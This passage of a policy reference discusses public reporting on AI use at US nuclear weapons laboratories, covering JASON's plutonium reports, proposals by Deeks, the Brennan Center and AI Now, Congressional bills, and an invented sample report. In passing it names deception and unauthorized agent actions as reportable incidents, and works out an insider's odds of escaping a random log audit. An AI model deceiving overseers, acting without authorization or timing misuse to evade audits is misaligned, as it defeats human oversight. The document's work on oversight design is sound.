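Some questions about nuclear weapons need expert judgment as well as a numerical answer. NNSA sometimes refers these to JASON, a group of scientists with security clearances, mostly from universities, who advise the government. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation manages the group's work.

JASON has studied several times how long plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, will keep working. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that each year about one in 30,000 atoms of plutonium-239 decays, which disturbs the atoms around it and leaves helium behind. If this damage weakened a pit too much, the warhead could fail. How long pits last affects a program worth tens of billions of dollars, because NNSA has cited aging as one reason to build new ones.

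In the public summary of its 2006 study, JASON concluded that most types of pit should last at least 100 years. Its next review, in 2019, was only a short letter. NNSA (2020) told the Senate this was because the study Congress wanted was too broad for one summer. In the letter, JASON reported no impending problems but urged NNSA to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible". It put its formal findings and recommendation in a secret appendix. NNSA also sent the Senate written responses from the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories.

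Congress then ordered a full study. JASON finished it in March 2026 with a two-page summary marked "Unclassified". When the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, requested the summary under FOIA, NNSA released the cover and blacked out all of the text.

The summary's cover limited distribution to NNSA and its contractors because the summary dealt with "critical technology". However, NNSA based the redactions on Exemption 5, which protects internal advice and discussion. In *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that the summaries of JASON's two earlier reviews had been public, and asked whether NNSA was suppressing science that did not support its plans.

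NNSA released the unclassified text on August 7, about three weeks later. The public could no longer use it to comment on NNSA's draft environmental study of pit production, because comments had closed on July 16. Lawyers for several groups had asked for the summary ten days before that deadline and received no answer, according to SRS Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026).

Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that the full report is still secret. The main conclusion of the summary, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), is that plutonium in the stockpile seems to be aging slowly and that the changes so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". The summary also lists the experiments that JASON wants NNSA to carry out next.

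The summary contains no measurements. It says that a pit's lifetime depends on the weapon but gives no estimate for any weapon, and it neither repeats nor withdraws the 100-year figure. Those details are presumably in the full report, and an enemy might learn something from the safety margins of a particular warhead. But JASON published a rough minimum lifetime in 2006, so it is less obvious why this summary had to omit a similar figure.

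Without such a figure, people on each side can find support for what they already believed. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) claims that little, if anything, has changed since 2006. But JASON wrote that some effects of aging began to appear after 2010. SRS Watch says the summary does not make new pits a priority, but the summary's main recommendation is that NNSA prioritize certain experiments "along with" the ability to produce pits. The critics are right that JASON sounds less urgent than in 2019, since it now says this ability "may be needed". NNSA disputes the critics' reading, according to Fretwell's *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (2026).

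Independent scientists can't settle the argument without the data. JASON asked for rigorous outside review of some of the statistical methods used to study aging, but much of that work required a security clearance. The public has to trust JASON, which relied partly on information from the weapons laboratories, and trust NNSA to release what JASON writes.

### Defining AI use and AI incidents

NNSA could borrow a good deal from these reports, but it could not count AI use the way it counts warheads. A warhead is a physical object, so two officials who inspect the same bunker should arrive at the same number. AI use has no agreed unit. If a scientist asks a model 40 questions in an afternoon, then sets up an agent that sends it 5,000 requests overnight, NNSA could count one user, two tasks or 5,040 requests. Requests from a few busy agents could hide what hundreds of scientists were doing,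 while a count of users would leave out almost all of the agents' activity.

ODNI has dealt with a similar problem by choosing a unit to count, explaining it with invented examples and recalculating old figures when it changes the method. NNSA could do the same without disclosing what anyone asked. Most of the work would come before the first report, because laboratories could not reconstruct requests or tasks they had not recorded consistently.

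"AI incident" is harder to define. Monitors can detect plutonium when a glove tears in PF-4, but no instrument detects a model's wrong answer. The laboratory would have to decide whether to count a mistake that a scientist catches within a minute. Counting every wrong answer might produce thousands of incidents a year and make the serious ones hard to find. If the laboratory counted only mistakes that reached a finished analysis, it might report none, either because the model was reliable or because nobody had checked. A count of incidents would therefore mean little unless the laboratory also disclosed how many answers it had reviewed.

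The safety board's inspectors partly avoid this problem because they describe events in words and decide for themselves what is worth reporting. An inspector of AI would need similar freedom, access to the model's logs, and enough technical knowledge to understand them. No outside body is known to have inspectors like this at Venado. The board could be a template for such a body, but Congress would have to give it authority over computers and the president would have to keep its seats filled.

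Scientific reviews of AI would have to be more frequent than those of plutonium have been. JASON's plutonium studies came out in 2006, 2019 and 2026, which may be often enough for a metal that changes over decades, but a laboratory might replace its AI model several times between two such studies. A review of how the laboratories test models would stay useful for longer than a review of one model, and might also be easier to publish.

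Officials may also object that AI makes public reports more dangerous. On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon removed 25 years of unclassified weapons-testing reports from its public website. It said adversaries could use AI to identify American weaknesses by combining scattered details, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Only people with a government access card can read the reports now. Senator Elizabeth Warren said hiding weapon malfunctions could cost service members their lives.

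The Pentagon's objection is reasonable for detailed descriptions of unfixed faults but weaker for old reports, which foreign governments had years to download and probably did. NNSA could make the same objection to a report on AI in weapons work. The objection would be most convincing for a list of the ways a particular model fails, and much less so for the number of people who use the model.

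## Proposals for a public report on AI in nuclear weapons work

Scholars, advocacy groups and members of Congress have proposed several ways to make the government report on its secret uses of AI. Most concern the military and the intelligence agencies, so they would need changes to work at NNSA. The list of project details that Tri-Valley CAREs wants from Livermore comes closest to a proposal for the weapons laboratories.

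### Deeks and the "double black box"

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former National Security Council lawyer, wrote the 2025 book *The Double Black Box* about national security AI in general. She argues that using AI in a secret program compounds two kinds of opacity. Outsiders cannot see into the program, and insiders cannot fully see how the AI reaches its conclusions.

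In a podcast about the book *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks said that secrecy makes it harder to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently, and to make them justify and answer for their decisions. An AI system can add to the difficulty by giving a plausible explanation that was not the real basis for its answer. Her host, Alan Rozenshtein, objected that people invent reasons too. Deeks replied that a committee can keep questioning a cabinet secretary whose answers seem unreasonable, which might be harder with a machine.

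The second kind of opacity is probably less of a problem in weapons research than in combat. A scientist can often check a model's answer against a simulation or an experiment without knowing how the model arrived at it. An officer with minutes to act on a recommended target may be unable to check it.

Deeks's main proposal, in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), is a law modeled on the covert action statute, which requires the president to approve secret operations abroad and tell Congress about them. The president would have to sign an "AI Determination" before an agency used a high-risk AI tool. This document would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and conclude that using the tool was necessary, lawful and worth the risk. The president would notify congressional committees soon afterward and keep them informed of significant failures and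 changes in use.

Venado would probably fall outside this law. Deeks's high-risk category covers tools that could start a war, use force or launch nuclear weapons on their own, tools that lead directly to detention or prosecution, and tools whose exposure could seriously damage foreign relations. A model that helps scientists study plutonium does not fit the first two groups, and NNSA has already announced Venado without apparent diplomatic harm. But Deeks also suggests a version in which cabinet members sign for their own departments. Under that version, the energy secretary could sign for Venado if Congress also widened the high-risk category.

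In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) questions how well the covert action model fits. A covert operation is a separate event that someone can approve, while an AI system may run in the background all day. A chatbot on a scientist's desktop may also run all day, so a regular report on overall use would suit NNSA better than a notice about each use.

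Deeks also wants "radical transparency", in which agencies explain to the public why they use AI, how they test it and how they train people not to defer to it. Patel worries that such explanations could become boilerplate. She would add more specific disclosures, such as unclassified summaries of the secret AI inventories that NSM-25 required. Internal watchdogs would almost certainly have to help write these summaries, and doing so would strengthen their position inside the agency. President Trump has since rescinded NSM-25, so the summaries would need a new legal basis.

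According to Deeks, allies are another possible check because they sometimes have access to American secrets. British weapons scientists already exchange nuclear secrets with the American laboratories under a 1958 agreement, and they could refuse to rely on results from a model that nobody had tested properly. But the public would be unlikely to hear about such a refusal.

At a lecture in March 2026, Deeks predicted that Congress would continue to take small steps unless a major crisis forced it to do more (Handrinos, 2026, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*).

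### The Brennan Center and the AI Now Institute

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, examined the Defense Department's AI in *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). Toh and Ayoub argue that commercial AI adds another layer of secrecy because companies keep the workings of their products secret even from the government. They accept that some information is too sensitive to publish, but want unclassified summaries that describe each high-impact system, link to its procurement records and explain how the agency carried out its safeguards. At NNSA, there would often be no government procurement record to link to, since the buyer may be an operating contractor.

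They also cite figures on military AI as an example of a useful disclosure that doesn't reveal any targets. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Pentagon's Maven system correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent of the time in snow, while soldiers were correct 84 percent of the time. Someone who saw only the first number would not know that people did better or that snow halved the system's accuracy.

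The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has concentrated on safety standards. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the debate about AI and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons has focused on hypothetical misuse and distracted people from the AI that militaries already use for surveillance and targeting. A later paper from the institute, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), argues that AI companies have replaced established safety methods with ill-defined ones, and that commercial models in defense systems should meet the same kind of risk thresholds as other safety-critical technology, such as nuclear systems.

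NNSA could meet this demand for better testing in secret, but the demand also affects what a public report should contain. A statement that the model passed its tests means very little unless NNSA decided beforehand how many errors it would accept. A single error threshold for everything a chatbot might do at a weapons laboratory is probably unrealistic, but NNSA could set one for a fixed list of test questions.

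### Bills in Congress

The most detailed bill on AI incidents is Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in June. It applies only to the Defense Department. Companies that supply the department with frontier models would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights, foreign attempts to access a model, a compromised supply chain, or tampering with training data or safety filters. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning" behavior, such as deception or unauthorized action by a model. The defense secretary would then have seven days to tell the Armed Services Committees.

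The secretary would also have to tell the committees about incidents that the department itself discovered. This would matter most for a system like Venado, because OpenAI presumably cannot see what happens there. However, the bill's definition of an incident focuses on security and dangerous behavior, so a model's ordinary mistake in a plutonium study would probably not count unless it posed a significant risk to national security. The section on incidents also does not require a public version of the reports.

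Senator Peter Welch's AWARE Act of 2024 would have required the Defense Department to keep a ledger of its AI-enabled weapons, targeting tools and decision aids, with a risk assessment for each. The ledger was to be unclassified as far as possible (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2024). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as defunct, but Toh and Ayoub still recommend it as a starting point.

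A draft section of the House's annual defense bill for fiscal 2027 would create a Defense Department program to report, track, analyze and fix AI incidents, according to the House Armed Services Committee. The committee approved its version of the bill by 44 votes to 12 in June (Salem, 2026, *Fiscal '27 NDAA passes HASC, heads to House floor*). The bill would also authorize $32.76 billion for NNSA, so lawmakers could use it to create a similar program there.

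Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI goes much further in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), proposing that Congress ban AI from certain government functions unless it passes a law approving a specific system. The president would have to submit test results, a list of authorized users and the planned safeguards. O'Keefe's examples are mostly about domestic power, such as prosecutions and intelligence-gathering inside the United States, and do not include weapons research. He concedes that a gridlocked Congress might handle approvals badly. The process would be especially awkward for frontier models, which change quickly, although he would let Congress approve some kinds of upgrade in advance.

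People who work on nuclear policy have also begun to write about AI companies. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* urges AI developers and nuclear policymakers to learn more about each other's fields. That would help officials and committee staff ask better questions, but it would not by itself inform the public.

### The case for secrecy

The most general argument against publishing is that facts that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret. NNSA might, for example, disclose how many scientists at each laboratory used a model and for what broad kinds of work. A foreign analyst could compare this information with budget documents, job advertisements and conference papers, and work out that a particular warhead program was in trouble. Each new report would give the analyst more to compare, and NNSA could not withdraw what it had already published.

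NNSA could prevent much of this by publishing a single rounded total for all its sites. But if Los Alamos and Sandia each mentioned their number of users in a newsletter, anyone could subtract those numbers from the total to estimate Livermore's. NNSA would have to make sure that the laboratories published nothing more specific than its own report. Los Alamos has published this kind of detail before, when it named o3.

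If a report names a model, adversaries also learn what to attack. They could buy access to the commercial version and look for questions it gets wrong, or try to tamper with the next version before it reaches a laboratory. Toh and Ayoub, who want more disclosure, warn that companies train and develop these models outside the military's cyber defenses.

A public report could name a model only after the laboratories have stopped using it. Naming it then would probably do little harm to security, since any competent intelligence service already considers OpenAI worth attacking. There would still be some risk, because a company's next model may share some of the old one's weaknesses. But the delay would make the report less useful. If researchers found a serious flaw in a commercial model, the public could not tell whether it affected weapons work until the laboratories had replaced the model.

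Publication could also make the information worse. A scientist who catches a model's mistake can report it or quietly fix it. Fixing it quietly becomes more attractive if the report might make headlines or lower the contractor's grade and fee. The published number of incidents would then fall, and the laboratory would lose information it needs to prevent further incidents.

Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The regulator generally does not fine them for inadvertent violations that they report promptly. NNSA could protect scientists in the same way, but the contractors that employ them would still have a reason to keep the number of reported incidents low. If NNSA promised never to cut a contractor's fee over reported incidents, it would lose some of its power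 over careless contractors. It might do better to penalize contractors only for incidents that staff knew about but did not report, and that reviewers then discovered.

A public report could also expose companies' trade secrets. An AI company could lose customers if NNSA announced that its model made twice as many mistakes as a competitor's. To avoid that risk, the company might refuse to sell to the laboratories or offer them an older model. Companies that sell to police and intelligence agencies have already used intellectual property law and confidentiality agreements to make agencies withhold information, according to Toh and Ayoub.

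A public report could leave out prices, code and training data. It could also combine the results for all the companies, but this would not hide a company's results if it were the only one, and OpenAI is the only company known to have a model on Venado. Any error rate for that machine would be OpenAI's, so NNSA would need OpenAI's permission to publish it, which it could get most easily before signing a contract. Toh and Ayoub similarly recommend that the Pentagon negotiate for the data it needs to audit commercial systems.

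NNSA could use a classified annex to give Congress whatever is still too sensitive to publish, but officials could also move anything embarrassing there. Congress could limit this by specifying which items must appear in the public part and requiring NNSA to say publicly when it has left one out.

### A sample report

The table shows what a one-page yearly report on the three weapons laboratories might contain. It is this reference's own illustration, and all the figures are invented.

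| Line | Invented entry | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | | |
| Models | Two in use, from two companies. One retired, with its name given. | Possible weaknesses in the retired model's successor |
| Users | About 800 | Very little, since the laboratories' total staff numbers are public |
| Sessions | About 40,000 | A large change in weapons work, if readers compare several years |
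| Kinds of work | Code and simulation 55%, searching and summarizing documents 30%, other 15% | A shift toward design work, if the categories are too narrow |
| **Safeguards** | | |
| Testing before classified use | Limit: 20 errors in 1,000 unclassified questions. Results: 11 and 17. | General reliability, which outsiders can measure if the commercial version is the same |
| Proposed uses | 60 reviewed, 9 rejected | Almost nothing about weapons |
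| Sessions checked afterward | 2,000, chosen at random | An insider's chances of getting caught |
| **Incidents** | | |
| Total | 12, of which users reported 8 and the random check found 4 | How often safeguards fail, but not where |
| Types | 9 errors in finished analyses, 2 cases of access to files without a need to know, 1 unauthorized action by an agent | The kinds of failure an attacker might try to cause |
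| Not yet fixed | 1 | The existence of a weakness that someone could still exploit |

The last line should probably go in the classified annex. An adversary who learns that a weakness remains has a reason to keep looking for it, while the public gains little from a snapshot of one day of the year. NNSA could instead publish the number of incidents that took more than six months to fix, after fixing them.

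Publishing the size of the random check is harder to justify. Reviewers looked at 2,000 of 40,000 sessions, or 5 percent. From that figure, an employee who misused the model in ten sessions could work out that the reviewers had about a 60 percent chance of missing all ten. But without it, readers could not judge what the number of incidents means. NNSA could publish last year's figure and change the size of the check each year, so that an insider would not know the current odds.

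The other lines seem safe enough to publish if NNSA keeps the categories broad. The line on proposed uses offers the most public benefit in the table relative to its risk, because it would show that someone reviews these uses and sometimes rejects them.

### Why incidents need a denominator

The 12 incidents in 40,000 sessions come to 0.3 per thousand. Suppose the laboratories took a computer offline for most of the following year, and their staff had only 5,000 sessions, with 4 incidents. Officials could truthfully announce in a press release that incidents had fallen by two thirds, but the rate would have risen to 0.8 per thousand, more than two and a half times the earlier rate.

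The higher rate might still be due to chance. If the true rate had stayed at 0.3 per thousand, 5,000 sessions would produce 1.5 incidents on average, and four or more about 7 percent of the time. Readers need both the number of incidents and the number of sessions to make this calculation.

Ranges are most misleading when readers use them to compare incident rates. Suppose NNSA reported 10 to 19 incidents in 25,000 to 49,999 sessions one year, and 0 to 9 incidents in under 25,000 sessions the next. The first year's rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.76 incidents per thousand sessions, and the second year's would be impossible to estimate. Readers would see both counts fall and might well conclude that the laboratories had become safer.

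The number of incidents found also depends on how thoroughly people look for them. In the sample report, a random check of 2,000 sessions found four incidents that no user had reported. If the other sessions were similar, all 40,000 would contain about 80 such incidents. Because this estimate is based on only four incidents, the real number could plausibly be from about 20 to 200, but it would almost certainly be higher than 12. A laboratory that checked more sessions the next year would find more incidents even if it were just as safe as before.

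The three laboratories would also have to count incidents the same way. In the podcast, Deeks described an experiment in which 52 programmers, in three groups, wrote software to enforce a speed limit. Using the same driving data, the groups issued very different numbers of tickets. They had to decide, for instance, whether a driver who sped twice within a few miles had committed one violation or two. An AI incident is much less precisely defined than a speed limit. If an agent opens 30 forbidden files in an hour, one laboratory might report one incident and another might report 30. Gillibrand's bill would have the defense secretary issue examples of reportable incidents, and NNSA would need to do the same before the first report.

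### Quarterly figures and yearly totals

Quarterly figures for each laboratory would be more useful than a yearly total to both researchers and spies. The invented figures below add up to the 40,000 sessions in the sample report.

| Quarter | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Second | 4,100 | 3,100 | 2,000 | 9,200 |
| Third | 4,000 | 6,900 | 2,100 | 13,000 |
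| Fourth | 3,900 | 2,900 | 2,000 | 8,800 |
| Year | 16,000 | 15,900 | 8,100 | 40,000 |

Something clearly happened at Livermore in the third quarter. NNSA's public documents show that Livermore is responsible for the nuclear design of the W80-4 and W87-1 warheads, so a foreign analyst could guess that one of them had reached a milestone or run into a problem. The explanation might be innocent, such as a training course, but the analyst would still know where and when to look for other signs.

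Most of this is not visible in the yearly total. The surge added roughly 11 percent to the laboratories' total, which would otherwise have been about 36,000 sessions. A reader who saw only "40,000" could not tell that a surge had occurred, or connect it to Livermore. Even someone who knew that the previous year's total was 36,000 could explain the increase in many ways, including a better model or more new employees.

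Rounding to the nearest 10,000 would hide even that increase, because both totals would become 40,000. But it would also turn the 5,000 sessions in the bad year into 10,000 and cut the incident rate from 0.8 per thousand to 0.4. Rounding to the nearest thousand is probably a better compromise, with quarterly figures for each laboratory in the classified annex.

Yearly totals could still reveal some secrets. If scientists discovered a flaw that affected several types of warhead, all three laboratories might use their models much more for months, and the total could jump. Congress could let NNSA delay a figure in such a case if NNSA disclosed the delay and an outside auditor agreed with the reason.

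The totals would also hide safety problems. If 10 of the 12 incidents happened at one laboratory in one month, the public would see only a low average for the year. The committees would see the cluster in the annex, but the public would have to trust them to act on it.

### Who could certify the report

NNSA has authority over the laboratories' records, so it would have to compile the figures no matter who certified them. It could also publish them fastest. But if it certified its own report, readers would again have to trust an agency's account of its own program. Toh and Ayoub compare a similar proposal, which would let some software companies certify their own testing for the Pentagon, to the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to let Boeing regulate parts of its own work. Experts believe that decision contributed to the design flaws behind two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

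The Energy Department's inspector general could probably certify the numbers soonest. Checking the number of incidents in a report against the laboratories' files is similar to the financial audits that the office already oversees. Judging the quality of a language model test takes different expertise, which the office may lack. The president can also fire the inspector general, which exposes the office to pressure.

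GAO is less exposed to that kind of pressure, but its reviews are often too slow for a yearly certificate. GAO would be more useful for checking every few years whether NNSA's definitions and tests made sense.

Deeks proposes an expert board, which Patel says should be independent, sit within the executive branch and have access to classified information. The board could include professional AI evaluators, who could judge the tests as well as count the incidents. Its members would need clearances, which take time to get and limit what they could publish afterward. The president might leave seats empty, as has happened at the nuclear safety board, and NNSA could redact what the board wrote, as it did at first with JASON's latest summary. Congress could reduce the risk of redaction by giving the board the right to publish its own unclassified conclusions after a classification review with a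 deadline.

As an alternative that would not depend on the president, O'Keefe suggests that Congress create its own AI research office, with cleared staff and secure computers, and divide much of the staff between the majority and minority parties. The minority's experts would have a reason to look for problems that the majority preferred to ignore, though they might also exaggerate those problems. Congress would also have to keep funding the office, and it eliminated its earlier Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

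The inspector general is therefore the most practical choice for certifying the yearly numbers, while either an expert board or a congressional office would be better at judging the tests. The inspector general could start without a new law if NNSA agreed to publish the report, but the other two would need Congress to act first.
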